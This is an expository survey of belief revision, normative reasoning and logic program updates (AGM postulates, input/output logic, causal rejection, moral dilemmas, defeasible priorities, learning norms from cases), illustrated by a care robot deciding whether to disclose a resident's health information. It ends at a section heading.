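| Kind of law | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Static | `coffee → hot` | Coffee is always a hot drink. |
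| Effect | `¬coffee → [buy] coffee` | If the agent has no coffee, it has one after buying. |
| Executability | `token → ⟨buy⟩⊤` | If the agent has a token, it can buy. |

Each of these laws can turn out to be false. The coffee may be cold, the machine may have run out of cups, or a blackout may prevent the purchase even though the agent has a token. The agent may also be wrong about whether it has a token, but it can correct that mistake without changing any of the laws.

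Now suppose the care robot sends a health report to the resident's daughter. The home forbids the robot to inform the neighbours, and according to its effect law, no neighbour knows what the report says after a message to the daughter. The robot then learns that the daughter shares her account with a neighbour. Its norm was right and it knew who the daughter was, but it approved a message that the norm forbade.

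To correct the law, the robot has to change its model of the action, which consists of possible states with arrows between them. The old law holds if every arrow for "send a message" leads to a state where no neighbour knows. To give up the law, the robot has to allow at least one arrow to a state where a neighbour does know. Varzinczak keeps such changes small by measuring the distance between the old model and the new one.

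The robot can replace the law in two ways. It can treat the outcome as uncertain, so that any message might reach a neighbour, or it can add a condition, so that a message reaches a neighbour only if the account is shared. With the first law, a cautious robot would stop sending reports to anyone. With the second, it can keep writing to relatives with private accounts, but it has to find out who has one.

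Wrong executability laws can instead lead the robot to rely on actions it cannot perform. If it believes it can always reach a nurse by phone, for example, it may leave a resident alone and rely on a call that does not go through.

After correcting the effect law, the robot has to reconsider its earlier messages. If the daughter has shared the account all along, the neighbour has been able to read every report since January. If the neighbour gained access only in May, the old law was true until then, and the reports sent before May complied with the norm. A corrected law about consequences therefore needs a start date, just as a new norm does.

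## Do the principles of belief revision hold for rules and norms?

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote their postulates for sentences that are true or false, and that an agent can negate or join with "and". A care robot's knowledge base also contains norms, which state requirements rather than facts, and rules with default negation, which let the robot draw conclusions from missing information. Both cause problems for the postulates.

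### Norms as pairs

A Norwegian regulation closes shops on Sundays, except those that mainly sell groceries and have a sales area of less than 100 square metres. *Norm-system revision* (Stolpe, 2010) uses this regulation to show how odd it would be to call such a norm true, since the authorities could just as well have chosen a different limit. Stolpe allows that some moral norms may be true, but a logic of norms also has to cover rules like this one. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen independently noticed the resulting puzzle in 1937. Logicians define "and", "not" and "follows from" in terms of truth, so it is unclear what it means for one norm to follow from another.

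The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen tried to avoid the puzzle by reasoning about descriptions of norms. For example, "Norwegian law requires motorists to drive on the right" is true, while the same claim about British law is false. Stolpe objects that this is either trivial or circular. If a legal system contains only norms someone has laid down, the descriptions merely list them. If it also contains whatever those norms imply, people must already know what norms imply to tell which descriptions are true.

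Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, starts from the norms themselves. A norm is a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires. The pair is not a sentence and has no truth value. If G is the set of norms and a describes the situation, the simplest operation, called simple-minded output, is

```
out(G, a)  =  Cn( G( Cn(a) ) )
```

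The agent works out everything that follows from the situation, collects the duties of all norms whose conditions are now met, and works out what follows from those duties. Suppose the care home has three norms. The robot must keep silent about a resident's health towards cousins and towards friends, and if it keeps silent, it must offer to fetch a nurse:

```
(cousin, silent)
(friend, silent)
(silent, offer)
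```

Makinson and van der Torre also defined stronger operations. Basic output allows reasoning by cases, and reusable output lets a duty trigger further norms as though the agent had already fulfilled it.

| Operation | The visitor is a cousin | The visitor is a cousin or a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded output | `silent` | no duty |
| Basic output | `silent` | `silent` |
| Reusable output | `silent`, `offer` | no duty |

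None of these operations lets the robot reason backwards from a duty to its condition. This avoids one problem with AGM revision, under which a robot that learned it must not tell a visitor something could conclude that the visitor was not a relative.

### Which postulates survive

Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre's *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (2016) develops a proposal they first made in 2009. It replaces the sentences of AGM with pairs, and logical consequence with an output operation. Most of the contraction postulates are easy to restate. For example, success now requires that the remaining norms not imply the one the agent has given up.

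The two postulates about giving up "p and q" cannot be applied to norms unchanged, because two norms with different conditions do not combine into a single pair. Revision has a similar problem, because the Levi identity requires the agent to first give up the negation of the new sentence, and a pair has no negation. A natural substitute for the negation of (a, x) is (a, ¬x), which demands the opposite in the same situation.

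Even the postulates that can be stated may conflict. Boella and colleagues show that the six basic contraction postulates are consistent only for some output operations. Recovery, which requires that adding back what the agent gave up also restores everything else lost with it, is possible with basic output but not with simple-minded output.

An example shows why. Suppose the robot must keep silent in every situation, which is the norm (⊤, silent), and the home then gives up the duty of silence towards relatives:

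```
original norm:     (⊤, silent)
given up:          (relative, silent)
kept:              (¬relative, silent)
later restored:    (relative, silent)
```

The original norm must also be removed, because it implies the duty towards relatives. After the home restores that duty, the robot has one duty to keep silent towards relatives and another to keep silent towards everyone else. If the robot doesn't know whether a visitor is a relative, neither condition is established, so under simple-minded output it has no duty to keep silent. Under basic output it does, because the duty holds in both possible cases.

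Keeping more of the old norms would not help simple-minded output. The restored norm applies only once the robot knows that the visitor is a relative. A duty of silence towards an unidentified visitor would therefore have to come from the norms the robot had kept. Those norms would then still include the original norm, which would violate the success principle. Reusable output fails for the same reason, since no norm in this store makes `relative` a duty.

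Recovery already gave a doubtful result for beliefs, when the robot concluded that Tom was next of kin because it had learned he was a cousin. Recovery's failure here is therefore not a strong objection to simple-minded output. The missing duty towards an unidentified visitor is more serious, and is a reason to use basic output in a robot that often doesn't know whom it is talking to.

Boella and colleagues find that results about belief bases generally carry over to stored rules, including two of Hansson's theorems about contraction. Transferring the AGM theory of closed belief sets is much more problematic. This is fairly good news for someone building an agent, since the agent stores a base anyway.

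### Exceptions as contractions

Stolpe criticises the 2009 proposal for listing postulates without constructing an operation to test them against. He gives a full AGM-style account of one operation, derogation, which limits the scope of a norm by adding exceptions to it. He also shows how to translate between derogation and ordinary contraction, so that results about one can be used for the other. He calls his counterpart to revision "amendment".

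One of Stolpe's examples is a typical data protection rule, under which an organisation may process personal information only if the person consents, a statute warrants it, or an agreement with the person requires it. The word "only" implies a general ban, and the listed cases are exceptions. When one of them applies, the ban no longer belongs to the set of applicable norms. This explains what Stolpe calls positive permission, which is permission that someone has explicitly granted. Negative permission is simpler, because it requires only that no norm forbids the action.

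The care home's disclosure norm can work in the same way. By default, the robot must keep silent when anyone asks about a resident's health. Permission to tell relatives is an exception to this duty:

```
default norm:             (asked, silent)
given up:                 (asked ∧ relative, silent)
kept:                     (asked ∧ ¬relative, silent)
added for objections:     (asked ∧ relative ∧ objects, silent)
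```

The default norm implies the third norm, which nobody stored separately. Derogation works on everything the norms imply, so this qualified version is available. By contrast, the robot that worked only with its stored sentences lost its qualified norm when Anna objected.

Someone still has to choose the exception. The default norm also implied that the robot must keep silent on Tuesdays. That duty does not imply a general duty of silence towards relatives, so a contraction that keeps as much as possible may keep it. The robot would then still tell nothing to relatives who visited on a Tuesday.

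The rival approach treats norms as propositional formulas, in a logic with two modal operators, one for norms and one for the obligations of individual agents. Formulas can be negated and joined, so all the AGM postulates can be stated, and a wide class of such logics has revision and contraction operators that satisfy them. Those postulates include recovery, so recovery's odd results may return. The approach must also explain what makes a norm true. Maranhão and colleagues suggest that different formal models suit different aspects of normative change, such as whether a rule is valid and what effects it produces. A designer may therefore not need a single theory that covers every aspect.

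### Two programs with the same models

Default negation causes a different problem. Consider two care robots with the following stores:

```
Robot A:   relative.   tell.
Robot B:   relative.   tell ← relative.
```

Both programs have the single stable model {relative, tell}. Both robots then receive the update `not relative`. Robot A keeps `tell` because it had stored it as a separate fact. Robot B loses `tell` because its only rule for it no longer applies. An operation that uses only the stable models cannot produce both results, since its input is the same in both cases.

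Researchers therefore looked for models that contain more information. An SE-model is a pair of sets of atoms (I, J), with I contained in J, where J must satisfy the program's rules and I must satisfy the program's reduct relative to J. Two programs have the same SE-models exactly when they are strongly equivalent, meaning that either can replace the other inside any larger program without changing its stable models. James Delgrande and colleagues used SE-models to adapt AGM revision to logic programs, and one of their operators satisfies all six of the adapted postulates. Slota and Leite (2013), in *The rise and fall of semantic rule updates based on SE-models*, did the same for update and found a serious flaw in the approach.

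The two robots illustrate the flaw. Their programs are strongly equivalent, since each has only one SE-model, in which I and J both contain `relative` and `tell`. An operator based on SE-models must therefore give both robots the same result. But there are two other properties that a rule update should have:

- Fact update: when the store and the update contain only facts, the newest information about each atom prevails and everything else stays the same.
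- Support: every atom that is true after the update is the head of some rule, old or new, whose body is true.

Fact update requires that Robot A still have `tell`. The operator must then give Robot B `tell` too, although B has no rule left to support it. So no operator that treats strongly equivalent programs alike can satisfy both fact update and support. According to Leite and Slota, this also applies to revision operators of this kind.

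Strong equivalence guarantees only that two programs give the same results when the same rules are added to both. An update can also disable an old rule, and the result then depends on which rule supported the conclusion.

The wording of the update matters too, as these two rules show:

```
not tell ← objects.
not objects ← tell.
```

The two rules are strongly equivalent because each only excludes the combination of `tell` and `objects`. But they can have different effects when the robot's store already contains both facts. Under causal rejection, which sets aside an older rule when a newer one contradicts it, updating with the first rule removes the permission, `tell`, while updating with the second removes the objection, `objects`. An operator that treats the rules as identical cannot reflect whether the home intended to respect the resident's objection or delete it.

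Slota and Leite (2017), in *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates*, propose a compromise. They describe a program by listing the models of each rule separately, so that `tell` and `tell ← relative` remain distinct. They also replace SE-models with what they call RE-models, which no longer require J to satisfy the rule, and this is enough to distinguish the two updates above. To update a program, their operators add exceptions to the models of the old rules. In the case of `not tell ← objects`, the result is equivalent to the following program:

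```
tell ← not objects.
objects.
not tell ← objects.
```

The old permission now has the exception that a programmer would otherwise have to write by hand. The operators ignore unimportant differences in how someone writes a rule, but preserve support and fact update. But the account is incomplete. Leite and Slota point out that it treats {`relative.`} and {`relative.`, `relative ← cousin.`} as different, even though they should behave alike under updates.

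### When an empty rule changes the result

Causal rejection handles Robots A and B correctly, but it has a defect of its own. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, illustrate it with this program:

```
day ← not night.
night ← not day.
stars ← night, not cloudy.
not stars.
```

The first two rules leave open whether it is day or night. At night, the third rule yields `stars`, which contradicts the fourth. The only stable model is therefore {day}. Now someone adds a newer rule:

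```
stars ← stars.
```

This rule is a tautology, so it should not change anything. But under the semantics that EVOLP uses, there is now a second stable model, {night, stars}. In this model the new rule's body is true, so it overrides the older rule for `not stars`. The tautology cannot establish `stars` by itself, but with the older rule overridden, the third rule does.

For a care robot, this could turn a contradiction into a permission. Suppose two managers' conflicting rules are in the same program, so that neither is newer:

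```
relative.
tell ← relative.
not tell.
```

There is no stable model, which at least alerts the home that something is wrong. If the next program in the sequence contains only the tautology `tell ← tell`, the conflict disappears and the robot may tell. The update `not tell ← not tell`, also a tautology, would instead have settled the conflict in favour of the ban.

Deleting tautologies from incoming messages isn't enough, because a longer cycle can have the same effect. Slota and colleagues give the example of `stars ← venus` and `venus ← stars`. Neither rule is a tautology, but they give no independent reason to believe in stars. Eiter and colleagues had also found that dynamic logic programs do not eliminate every kind of circularity.

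The refined semantics, which Alferes, Leite and others published in 2005, solves the problem by changing one symbol in the definition of Rejects(M). The condition i < j becomes i ≤ j, so contradictory rules in the same program also reject each other. This changes what happens to the guess {night, stars}:

| | Original definition | Refined definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected rules | `not stars` | `not stars` and `stars ← night, not cloudy` |
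| Default assumptions | `not day`, `not cloudy` | `not day`, `not cloudy` |
| Atoms that the remaining rules yield | `night`, `stars` | `night` |
| Is {night, stars} a stable model? | yes | no |

Under the refined definition, the only remaining support for `stars` is `stars ← stars`, which applies only if `stars` already holds. The definition does not hide real contradictions. In the two-manager case, the permission and the ban now reject each other, so the robot can derive neither `tell` nor `not tell`. It also cannot assume `not tell` by default, because the store still contains an applicable rule for `tell`, so no guess passes the check, with or without the tautology.

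Leite and Slota concede that replacing < with ≤ looks like a technical trick. An equivalent definition, also from 2005, makes the idea clearer by assigning a number to each atom. A rule can support its head, or override another rule, only if its head has a higher number than everything in its body. The rule `stars ← stars` can never meet this condition. In the cycle with Venus, each of the two atoms would need a higher number than the other, so conclusions must build up from something outside the cycle.

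The difference between the original and refined definitions matters only when atoms depend on each other in a circle. Without such cycles, all the main versions of causal rejection give the same stable models. But a moral agent's program may well contain cycles like the one between day and night.

Strong negation requires a further repair. Suppose one nurse has recorded `objects` and another `¬objects`, so the program has no stable model. The home then finds that the first entry was a mistake and cancels it with `not objects`. The robot should now believe `¬objects`, but the usual way of adding strong negation to the refined semantics prevents this. It gives the entry `objects` a companion rule, `not ¬objects`. The update cancels the entry but not the companion rule, which still conflicts with the second nurse's record. Slota and colleagues build strong negation into the semantics directly,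 so the robot believes `¬objects` after the update.

### Comparing the approaches

Most proposals for revising or updating logic programs belong to one of the families below. The third column shows whether an approach preserves both support and fact update, and the fourth shows whether it ignores tautologies.

| Family | How it resolves a conflict | Support and fact update | Ignores tautologies |
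|---|---|---|---|
| Original causal rejection | a newer rule overrides an older one that it contradicts | yes | no |
| Refined semantics | the same, but contradictory rules of equal age also reject each other | yes | yes |
| Preferences | newer rules rank above older ones | yes | no |
| Largest compatible subset | the agent drops as few old rules as it can | yes | no |
| SE-models | the agent moves to the closest models of the new program | never both | updates do, revisions do not |
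| Exceptions to rules | the agent adds exceptions to the old rules | yes | yes, but longer cycles can still affect the result |

Suppose a resident of the care home has refused consent, stored as `¬consent`, and the home later adds the general rule `consent ← not ¬consent`, meaning that residents consent unless they have refused. Under the preference-based operators that Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits proposed in 2007, the robot worryingly concludes that she consents, because the newer rule takes priority, including its assumption that there is no refusal. EVOLP's semantics and the refined semantics both keep her refusal. Leite and Slota likewise consider it more natural for a known fact to outweigh a later default.

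Keeping the largest compatible subset can be dangerous in another way. If the store contains `tell`, `objects` and a constraint against having both, dropping any one of the three restores consistency. In Sakama and Inoue's version, all three repairs are equally good, so one possible result is a robot without the constraint. The repair happens even if the update is empty. Leite and Slota argue that this may be acceptable in revision, where the old beliefs may have been wrong, but not in an update when nothing has changed. They compare it to a chess puzzle in which two queens already attack each other, where announcing that nobody has moved should not produce a solution.

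Leite and Slota knew of no efficient native implementation of any of these approaches in 2022. The versions of causal rejection, including the refined one, are the easiest to run. A translation for each turns a sequence of programs into a single ordinary program, with extra atoms to keep track of time and rejected rules. Standard solvers such as clasp and dlv can then compute the stable models, although the extra atoms and rules may slow them down considerably. The preference-based operators of 2007 produce programs with priorities, which must be translated again before these solvers can use them. Several of the original researchers built prototypes, but these are no longer easy to obtain.

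The translated program cannot replace the robot's store, because later updates have to apply to the original sequence. In general, no ordinary program in the original vocabulary can replace the sequence either. For example, updating {`relative.`, `tell ← relative.`} with `not relative ← not tell` gives two stable models, one empty and the other {relative, tell}, but an ordinary program can never have one stable model that contains another. Slota and Leite condensed the sequence for two early versions of causal rejection by allowing more complex rules. It was still not known in 2022 whether this is possible for the refined semantics, so a robot that uses it has to keep every update it has received.

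## Does a conflict between duties always call for a revision?

When a new belief contradicts old ones, a belief revision operator removes at least one belief. A conflict between duties does not always require this. Suppose the care home requires the robot to keep silent about the health of any resident who has objected to disclosure, and to inform a resident's next of kin whenever she goes to hospital. Anna has objected. One night she falls and an ambulance takes her to hospital. The robot must either call her daughter, who is her next of kin, or keep silent.

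Philosophers as different as Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that an adequate moral theory never leaves an agent with two such duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the best-known argument for that view. Here O stands for "the robot ought to" and C for "the robot can":

```
1.  O(inform)                          the duty to the daughter
2.  O(silent)                          the duty to Anna
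3.  not C(inform ∧ silent)             the robot cannot do both
4.  if O(A) and O(B), then O(A ∧ B)    duties combine
5.  if O(A), then C(A)                 ought implies can
6.  O(inform ∧ silent)                 from 1, 2 and 4
7.  not O(inform ∧ silent)             from 3 and 5
```

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The two duties alone do not, because the denial of "the robot ought to inform" is "it is not the case that the robot ought to inform", which is weaker than "the robot ought not to inform".

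In a logic-based agent, premises 4 and 5 are usually part of the reasoner, and premise 3 is a fact. If the robot's facts are correct, it can give up only the duties. Some reasoners include premise 4 implicitly. Simple-minded output, for example, combines a duty to inform and a duty not to inform into a contradiction, and then derives a duty to do anything at all.

Another argument reaches a contradiction without premises 4 and 5. It assumes that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it involves, and that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, as most logics of duty hold. Keeping silent involves not informing the daughter, so the robot's duty to keep silent brings with it a duty not to inform her. Informing her is then both obligatory and forbidden, which contradicts the second assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these two principles have a better claim to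 be true by definition than premises 4 and 5, although most of the debate has been about those premises.

### What remains of the losing duty

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected premise 4 in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". When two beliefs conflict, learning that one is true shows that the other is false. Williams held that conflicts between duties are different. If the robot keeps silent for Anna's sake, that does not show that it had no duty to her daughter, and it may still owe the daughter something.

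In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds his remedy, dropping premise 4, too crude. A robot that must call an ambulance and must stay with Anna should be able to conclude that it must do both, but it can't without that premise. Beirlaen instead lets duties combine only where "ought implies can" allows it, which blocks line 6 in Anna's case without affecting ordinary cases. This restriction doesn't block the other argument, so anyone who accepts real dilemmas also has to weaken a second principle.

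Williams also appealed to what people feel after a conflict. The usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had only him to console her. Guilt would be appropriate whichever he chose. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he would have done wrong either way, and the dilemma was real.

Opponents reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will feel intense regret, but she has done nothing wrong. The student's bad feeling might be regret too, and calling it guilt presupposes that he did wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, likewise argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

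The dispute matters here for what a robot should still do after the conflict, such as explaining to the daughter why nobody called, rather than for what the robot feels. Ross denied that dilemmas were real, but thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee. Both sides therefore accept that an overridden duty can leave a further obligation, and a robot that has deleted the duty has no record of the reason for that obligation.

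### How opponents explain the hard cases

Those who deny real dilemmas usually say that one duty overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind and now asks for it back. Preventing harm matters more than returning the weapon on demand, so he should keep it. When it is less clear which duty prevails, they point out that not knowing doesn't show that neither does. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that an adequate moral theory must exclude genuine dilemmas.

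This reply is hard to defend when a norm conflicts with itself. Suppose two residents fall at the same moment and the robot can lift only one. The same norm requires it to help each of them, and a norm can't override itself. Opponents answer that the robot's real duty is to help one or the other, just as someone who can save only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either. This answer is less convincing when every option is terrible, as in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die.

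The distinction affects what the robot should do next. If it doesn't know whether Anna's objection outweighs her daughter's claim, it should ask the nurse on duty. But asking only wastes time if two residents are lying on the floor and neither has the stronger claim.

### Rules that people could obey somewhere

The philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus accepted that dilemmas are real but denied in 1980 that they make a moral code inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The home's two norms are consistent in this sense, because the robot can follow both in a world where no resident who has objected ever goes to hospital.

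The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the compatibility of two duties in some other possible world is no comfort to someone who faces a conflict between them in this one. A defence lawyer has to keep her client's confidences and be candid with the court. If her client commits perjury, it does not help her to know that she could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lie under oath.

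For someone maintaining a knowledge base, another weakness of Marcus's definition is that it lets through some plain mistakes. Suppose one manager enters a rule that the robot must tell relatives and another enters a rule that it must not. The robot breaks neither rule in a world where no resident has relatives, so the pair is consistent by this definition. A more useful check is whether the robot can ever obey both norms in a situation where at least one of them applies. The norms about hospital stays and objections pass this check, but the two managers' rules fail it.

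### Keeping both norms

If the robot deleted the hospital norm after Anna's fall, it would stay silent next week when a resident who never objected goes to hospital. Contracting a belief base has this effect because it removes whole stored sentences. Deleting the norm about fallen residents because two of them fell at once would be even worse. A store can avoid such losses in several ways.

One option is to write the exception into the norm, as in `inform ← hospital, not objects`. The philosopher Alan Donagan similarly held that moral rules are absolute and that apparent exceptions are conditions already contained in them. This works well for a robot when the home can foresee the exceptions. But once the exception is in the rule, the hospital norm doesn't apply to Anna, and nothing in the store indicates that her daughter had a claim.

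Priorities among defeasible rules keep that information. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a default rule has a condition, an assumption and a conclusion. The reasoner may draw the conclusion if the condition holds and the assumption is consistent with everything it has concluded so far:

```
r1:   hospital  :  inform   /   inform
r2:   objects   :  silent   /   silent
```

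If the reasoner applies r1 first, it concludes `inform`, which contradicts the assumption of r2 and blocks r2. If it applies r2 first, it concludes `silent`, which blocks r1. The robot therefore has two possible sets of conclusions, like a program with two stable models, and no decision. Ranking r2 above r1 makes the reasoner apply r2 first, so only `silent` remains. Both rules stay in the store, and the robot can still find that the condition of r1 was met.

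The philosopher John Horty built a theory of reasons on defaults of this kind. Anna's hospital stay is a reason to inform her family because it triggers a default, and it is still a reason when a stronger default overrides it. This comes close to what Williams wanted, without a contradiction. But Ross doubted that moral rules have a fixed ranking. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, yet keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm. The home may therefore need priorities that depend on the circumstances.

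A different approach leaves the conflict unresolved but stops unrelated duties from following from it. Lou Goble developed logics that do this by restricting the principle that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it involves. They allow almost as many inferences as standard deontic logic, the usual modal logic of obligation, but only if the user adds certain statements by hand. In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) strengthen these logics so that users no longer have to add those statements.

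The robot must still choose an action. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives each norm a weight and compares decisions by the total weight of the norms they violate. When the agent is uncertain about the facts, it judges each decision by the worst case compatible with its beliefs. Suppose the norm to respect an objection has weight 5, the norm to inform next of kin has weight 3, and the robot isn't sure whether Anna objected. Calling the daughter could violate the first norm and keeping silent violates the second, so the robot keeps silent. It would keep silent even if an objection were very unlikely, because the worst case doesn't depend on probability. Someone also has to choose the weights, which is no easier than choosing priorities.

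### When one person's instructions conflict

Some conflicts arise because a person has changed her mind. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) presents the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus, which infers what a speaker currently believes about right and wrong from everything she has said. It keeps all her statements and the times she made them, and lets later statements block some of the conclusions drawn from earlier ones. Olson's examples are about helping a friend cook, and the table gives equivalents from the care home.

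| Type of conflict | Relation between the actions | What the nurse says, in order | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the same | "Phone the daughter on Mondays." "Don't phone her in the mornings." | no call on Monday mornings |
| Indirect | one is a kind of the other | "Don't share news of Anna's health." "Phone her daughter about any fall." | phone about falls, share nothing else |
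| Intersecting | they overlap | "Talk to the daughter." "Don't share news of Anna's health." | talk to her about something else |

The calculus relies on a difference between what prohibitions and duties imply. A prohibition covers every more specific version of the action, so a ban on sharing health news is also a ban on sharing it with neighbours. A duty covers more general versions of the action instead. A duty to phone the daughter about a fall therefore includes a duty to phone her, but a duty to phone her doesn't include a duty to phone her about a fall.

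The indirect case shows how this works:

1. At time 1, the nurse forbids sharing news of Anna's health. The robot concludes that it may not phone the daughter about a fall or tell a neighbour anything.
2. At time 2, the nurse says that it must phone the daughter about any fall. This is inconsistent with part of what the robot inferred from the ban, so that part lapses.
3. The robot now believes that it must make this call. Telling a neighbour is neither a way of phoning the daughter nor a broader description of it, so the ban still covers neighbours.

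If the nurse makes the same statements in the opposite order, the later and more general ban cancels the duty to phone. Olson concludes that, within this calculus, only preferring the latest statement resolves a real conflict. There is no conflict in the other cases that specificity seems to decide. For example, if the nurse says that Anna must have some exercise and that a walk is optional, the robot can follow both statements, whichever comes first, because other kinds of exercise would do.

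The result for the reversed order is a little worrying. A nurse who asks in March for a call about any fall, and in April tells the robot not to share news of Anna's health, may have meant only that it shouldn't tell visitors. The calculus treats her later statement as a change of mind, or as a sign that the robot had inferred too much from the earlier one, so the calls stop. A rule that always favoured the more specific instruction would keep the calls going, but she could then never cancel an instruction with a general ban, so the robot would do better to ask her what she meant.

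Olson acknowledges several limits. Checking whether anything blocks a conclusion can involve infinitely many statements, so an implementation must restrict the search or risk never finishing. The proofs assume that a speaker never makes two inconsistent statements at the same moment, and that the hierarchy of actions has no cycles. The robot also needs enough background knowledge to recognise, for instance, that phoning about a fall is a way of sharing health news. Olson had to correct the blocking conditions in the original version, *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), written with Roberto Salas-Damian and Kenneth Forbus.

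The calculus also deals with only one speaker at a time, so it cannot settle a disagreement between the nurse and the daughter. It establishes what a speaker wants, but Olson uses moral axioms to determine whether the robot should comply.

### Changing only the priorities

When an agent's rules are sound but its conclusion is wrong, the ranking of the rules may be wrong. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, study revisions that change only this ranking and keep every fact and rule. They compare this to a court case, where a lawyer can't change the law but can argue that one provision prevails over another.

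In one of their examples, a couple with cystic fibrosis want medically assisted reproduction so that they can have a healthy child. They are not sterile, and an Italian statute reserves the procedure for sterile couples, but standard medical practice in 15 European countries would allow it. The Italian judge ranks the statute above medical practice and refuses. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, so the couple may go ahead.

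In defeasible logic, a conclusion is accepted if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable opposing rule is weaker than some applicable supporting rule. Two opposed rules of equal strength therefore block each other, and the rest of the store is unaffected. Changing the ranking of the rules can remove an accepted conclusion, replace it with its opposite, or establish one that was undecided. Governatori and colleagues match these changes to contraction, revision and expansion in AGM, respectively.

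Some conclusions can't be changed in this way. If no rule opposes any step in the reasoning, there is nothing to rank higher. The same can be true when rules do conflict. Suppose the robot may tell the stepson because he is a relative, and also because he is Anna's guardian. The staff dispute whether an old document is genuine, and the store has a rule for each side. He is not a relative if the document is genuine, and he is not her guardian if it is forged. To remove the permission, the home would need a ranking under which the document is both genuine and forged, and no such ranking exists.

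Olivieri, Cristani and Scannapieco (2019) show, as the main result of *Revision of defeasible preferences*, that finding a ranking that changes a particular verdict is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical puzzles into defeasible rules. Ranking the rule for a statement above the rule for its opposite amounts to calling the statement true, so finding the right ranking solves the puzzle. Checking the effect of a given ranking takes time proportional to the size of the store.

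They also find that only a few of the AGM postulates hold. Inclusion, for instance, fails because contraction can add conclusions, as when a robot stops believing that Anna objected and concludes that it is permitted to tell. Recovery fails because several rankings can restore a lost conclusion, and the robot may not pick the one it had before.

The robot may also have to rank its priorities. If the store ranks norm A above B and B above C, and the management now ranks C above A, the robot must drop one of the old comparisons. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) concludes that revising a preference requires preferences over the comparisons themselves.

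A new priority also affects future cases. Suppose Anna is dying, and the home decides that her daughter must know. If the home ranks the hospital norm above the objection norm, the robot will call the family of every resident who goes to hospital, even if the resident objected. If the home instead adds a narrower norm for dying residents and ranks that above the objection norm, the verdict changes for Anna but not for residents who aren't dying.

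### Outweighed or mistaken?

Before changing anything, the home should check premise 3, that the robot can't fulfil both duties. If Anna is awake in hospital, a nurse can ask her whether her daughter may know, and Anna's consent would remove the conflict. The conflict may also come from a factual error, for example if another resident made the objection.

If the conflict is real, the robot can compare the situations in which the norms apply. Two norms that apply in the same situations and always require opposite things, like the two managers' rules, can't both stay as they are. If one norm covers only some of the situations that the other covers, the narrower norm is probably an exception and should rank higher, since otherwise it would never have any effect. If the norms only partly overlap, as with hospital stays and objections, each also applies in situations where the other doesn't, which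 is a good reason to keep both.

This comparison does not show whether a norm was right in the first place. The home can check by imagining the same case without the winning norm. If Anna had not objected, the robot should have called her daughter about the hospital stay, so the hospital norm was sound and Anna's objection outweighed it. An objection also defeats the old norm that let the robot tell relatives as long as the resident said nothing, and the two conflicts look much the same in the store. But if the home concludes that the robot should have kept quiet even without the objection, the old norm was wrong, and adding an exception for residents who object would leave the error in place for everyone who has not objected.

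## How does an agent acquire ethical rules from cases and instructions?

So far, people have written every norm in the care robot's store by hand. This is hard because professional codes usually state only broad principles. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) gives the example of customer service codes that demand honesty, confidentiality and empathy. Experts cannot write in advance all the intermediate rules needed to apply such principles to particular situations. People often find it easier to judge a single case or give a single instruction, so researchers have tried to build norms from these judgments and instructions.

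### Finding a rule that fits the cases

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces a logic program. Given background knowledge and a set of labelled cases, it searches for rules that yield the right label for every case. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, require the labels to hold in every stable model of the background knowledge combined with the new rules. The designer also specifies which atoms may appear in the heads and bodies of those rules. This restriction, called the language bias, keeps the search manageable but prevents the learner from finding any rule that needs a condition the designer left out.

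Suppose a nurse labels four visits to the care home. The learned rules may have the head `tell(V)`, where V is a visit, and the conditions `relative(V)`, `evening(V)` and `objects(V)`, each with or without `not`.

| Visit | Facts on record | Nurse's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | relative | tell |
| 2 | none (a courier) | keep silent |
| 3 | relative, evening, objects | keep silent |
| 4 | relative, evening | tell |

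After visits 1 and 2, the only rule with a single condition that fits is `tell(V) ← relative(V)`. At visit 3 this rule gives the wrong answer, so the learner has to revise it. Corapi and colleagues measure a revision by the number of edits it takes, where an edit deletes a rule, adds a fact, or adds or deletes a condition. Two revisions fit the first three visits with one edit each:

```
tell(V) ← relative(V), not objects(V).
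tell(V) ← relative(V), not evening(V).
```

Both versions are minimal, so counting edits doesn't help choose between them. Visit 4 rules out the version about evenings. Without that visit, the robot might have learned to keep quiet in the evening and tell relatives everything during the day, regardless of what the resident had said.

The learner also reproduces the policy behind the labels. The nurse labelled visit 1 "tell" without any record of consent, so the learned rule treats a missing record as consent.

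Dyoub and colleagues prefer this kind of learning to statistical methods partly because it suits fields such as ethics, where training examples are scarce.

### Duties that count by degree

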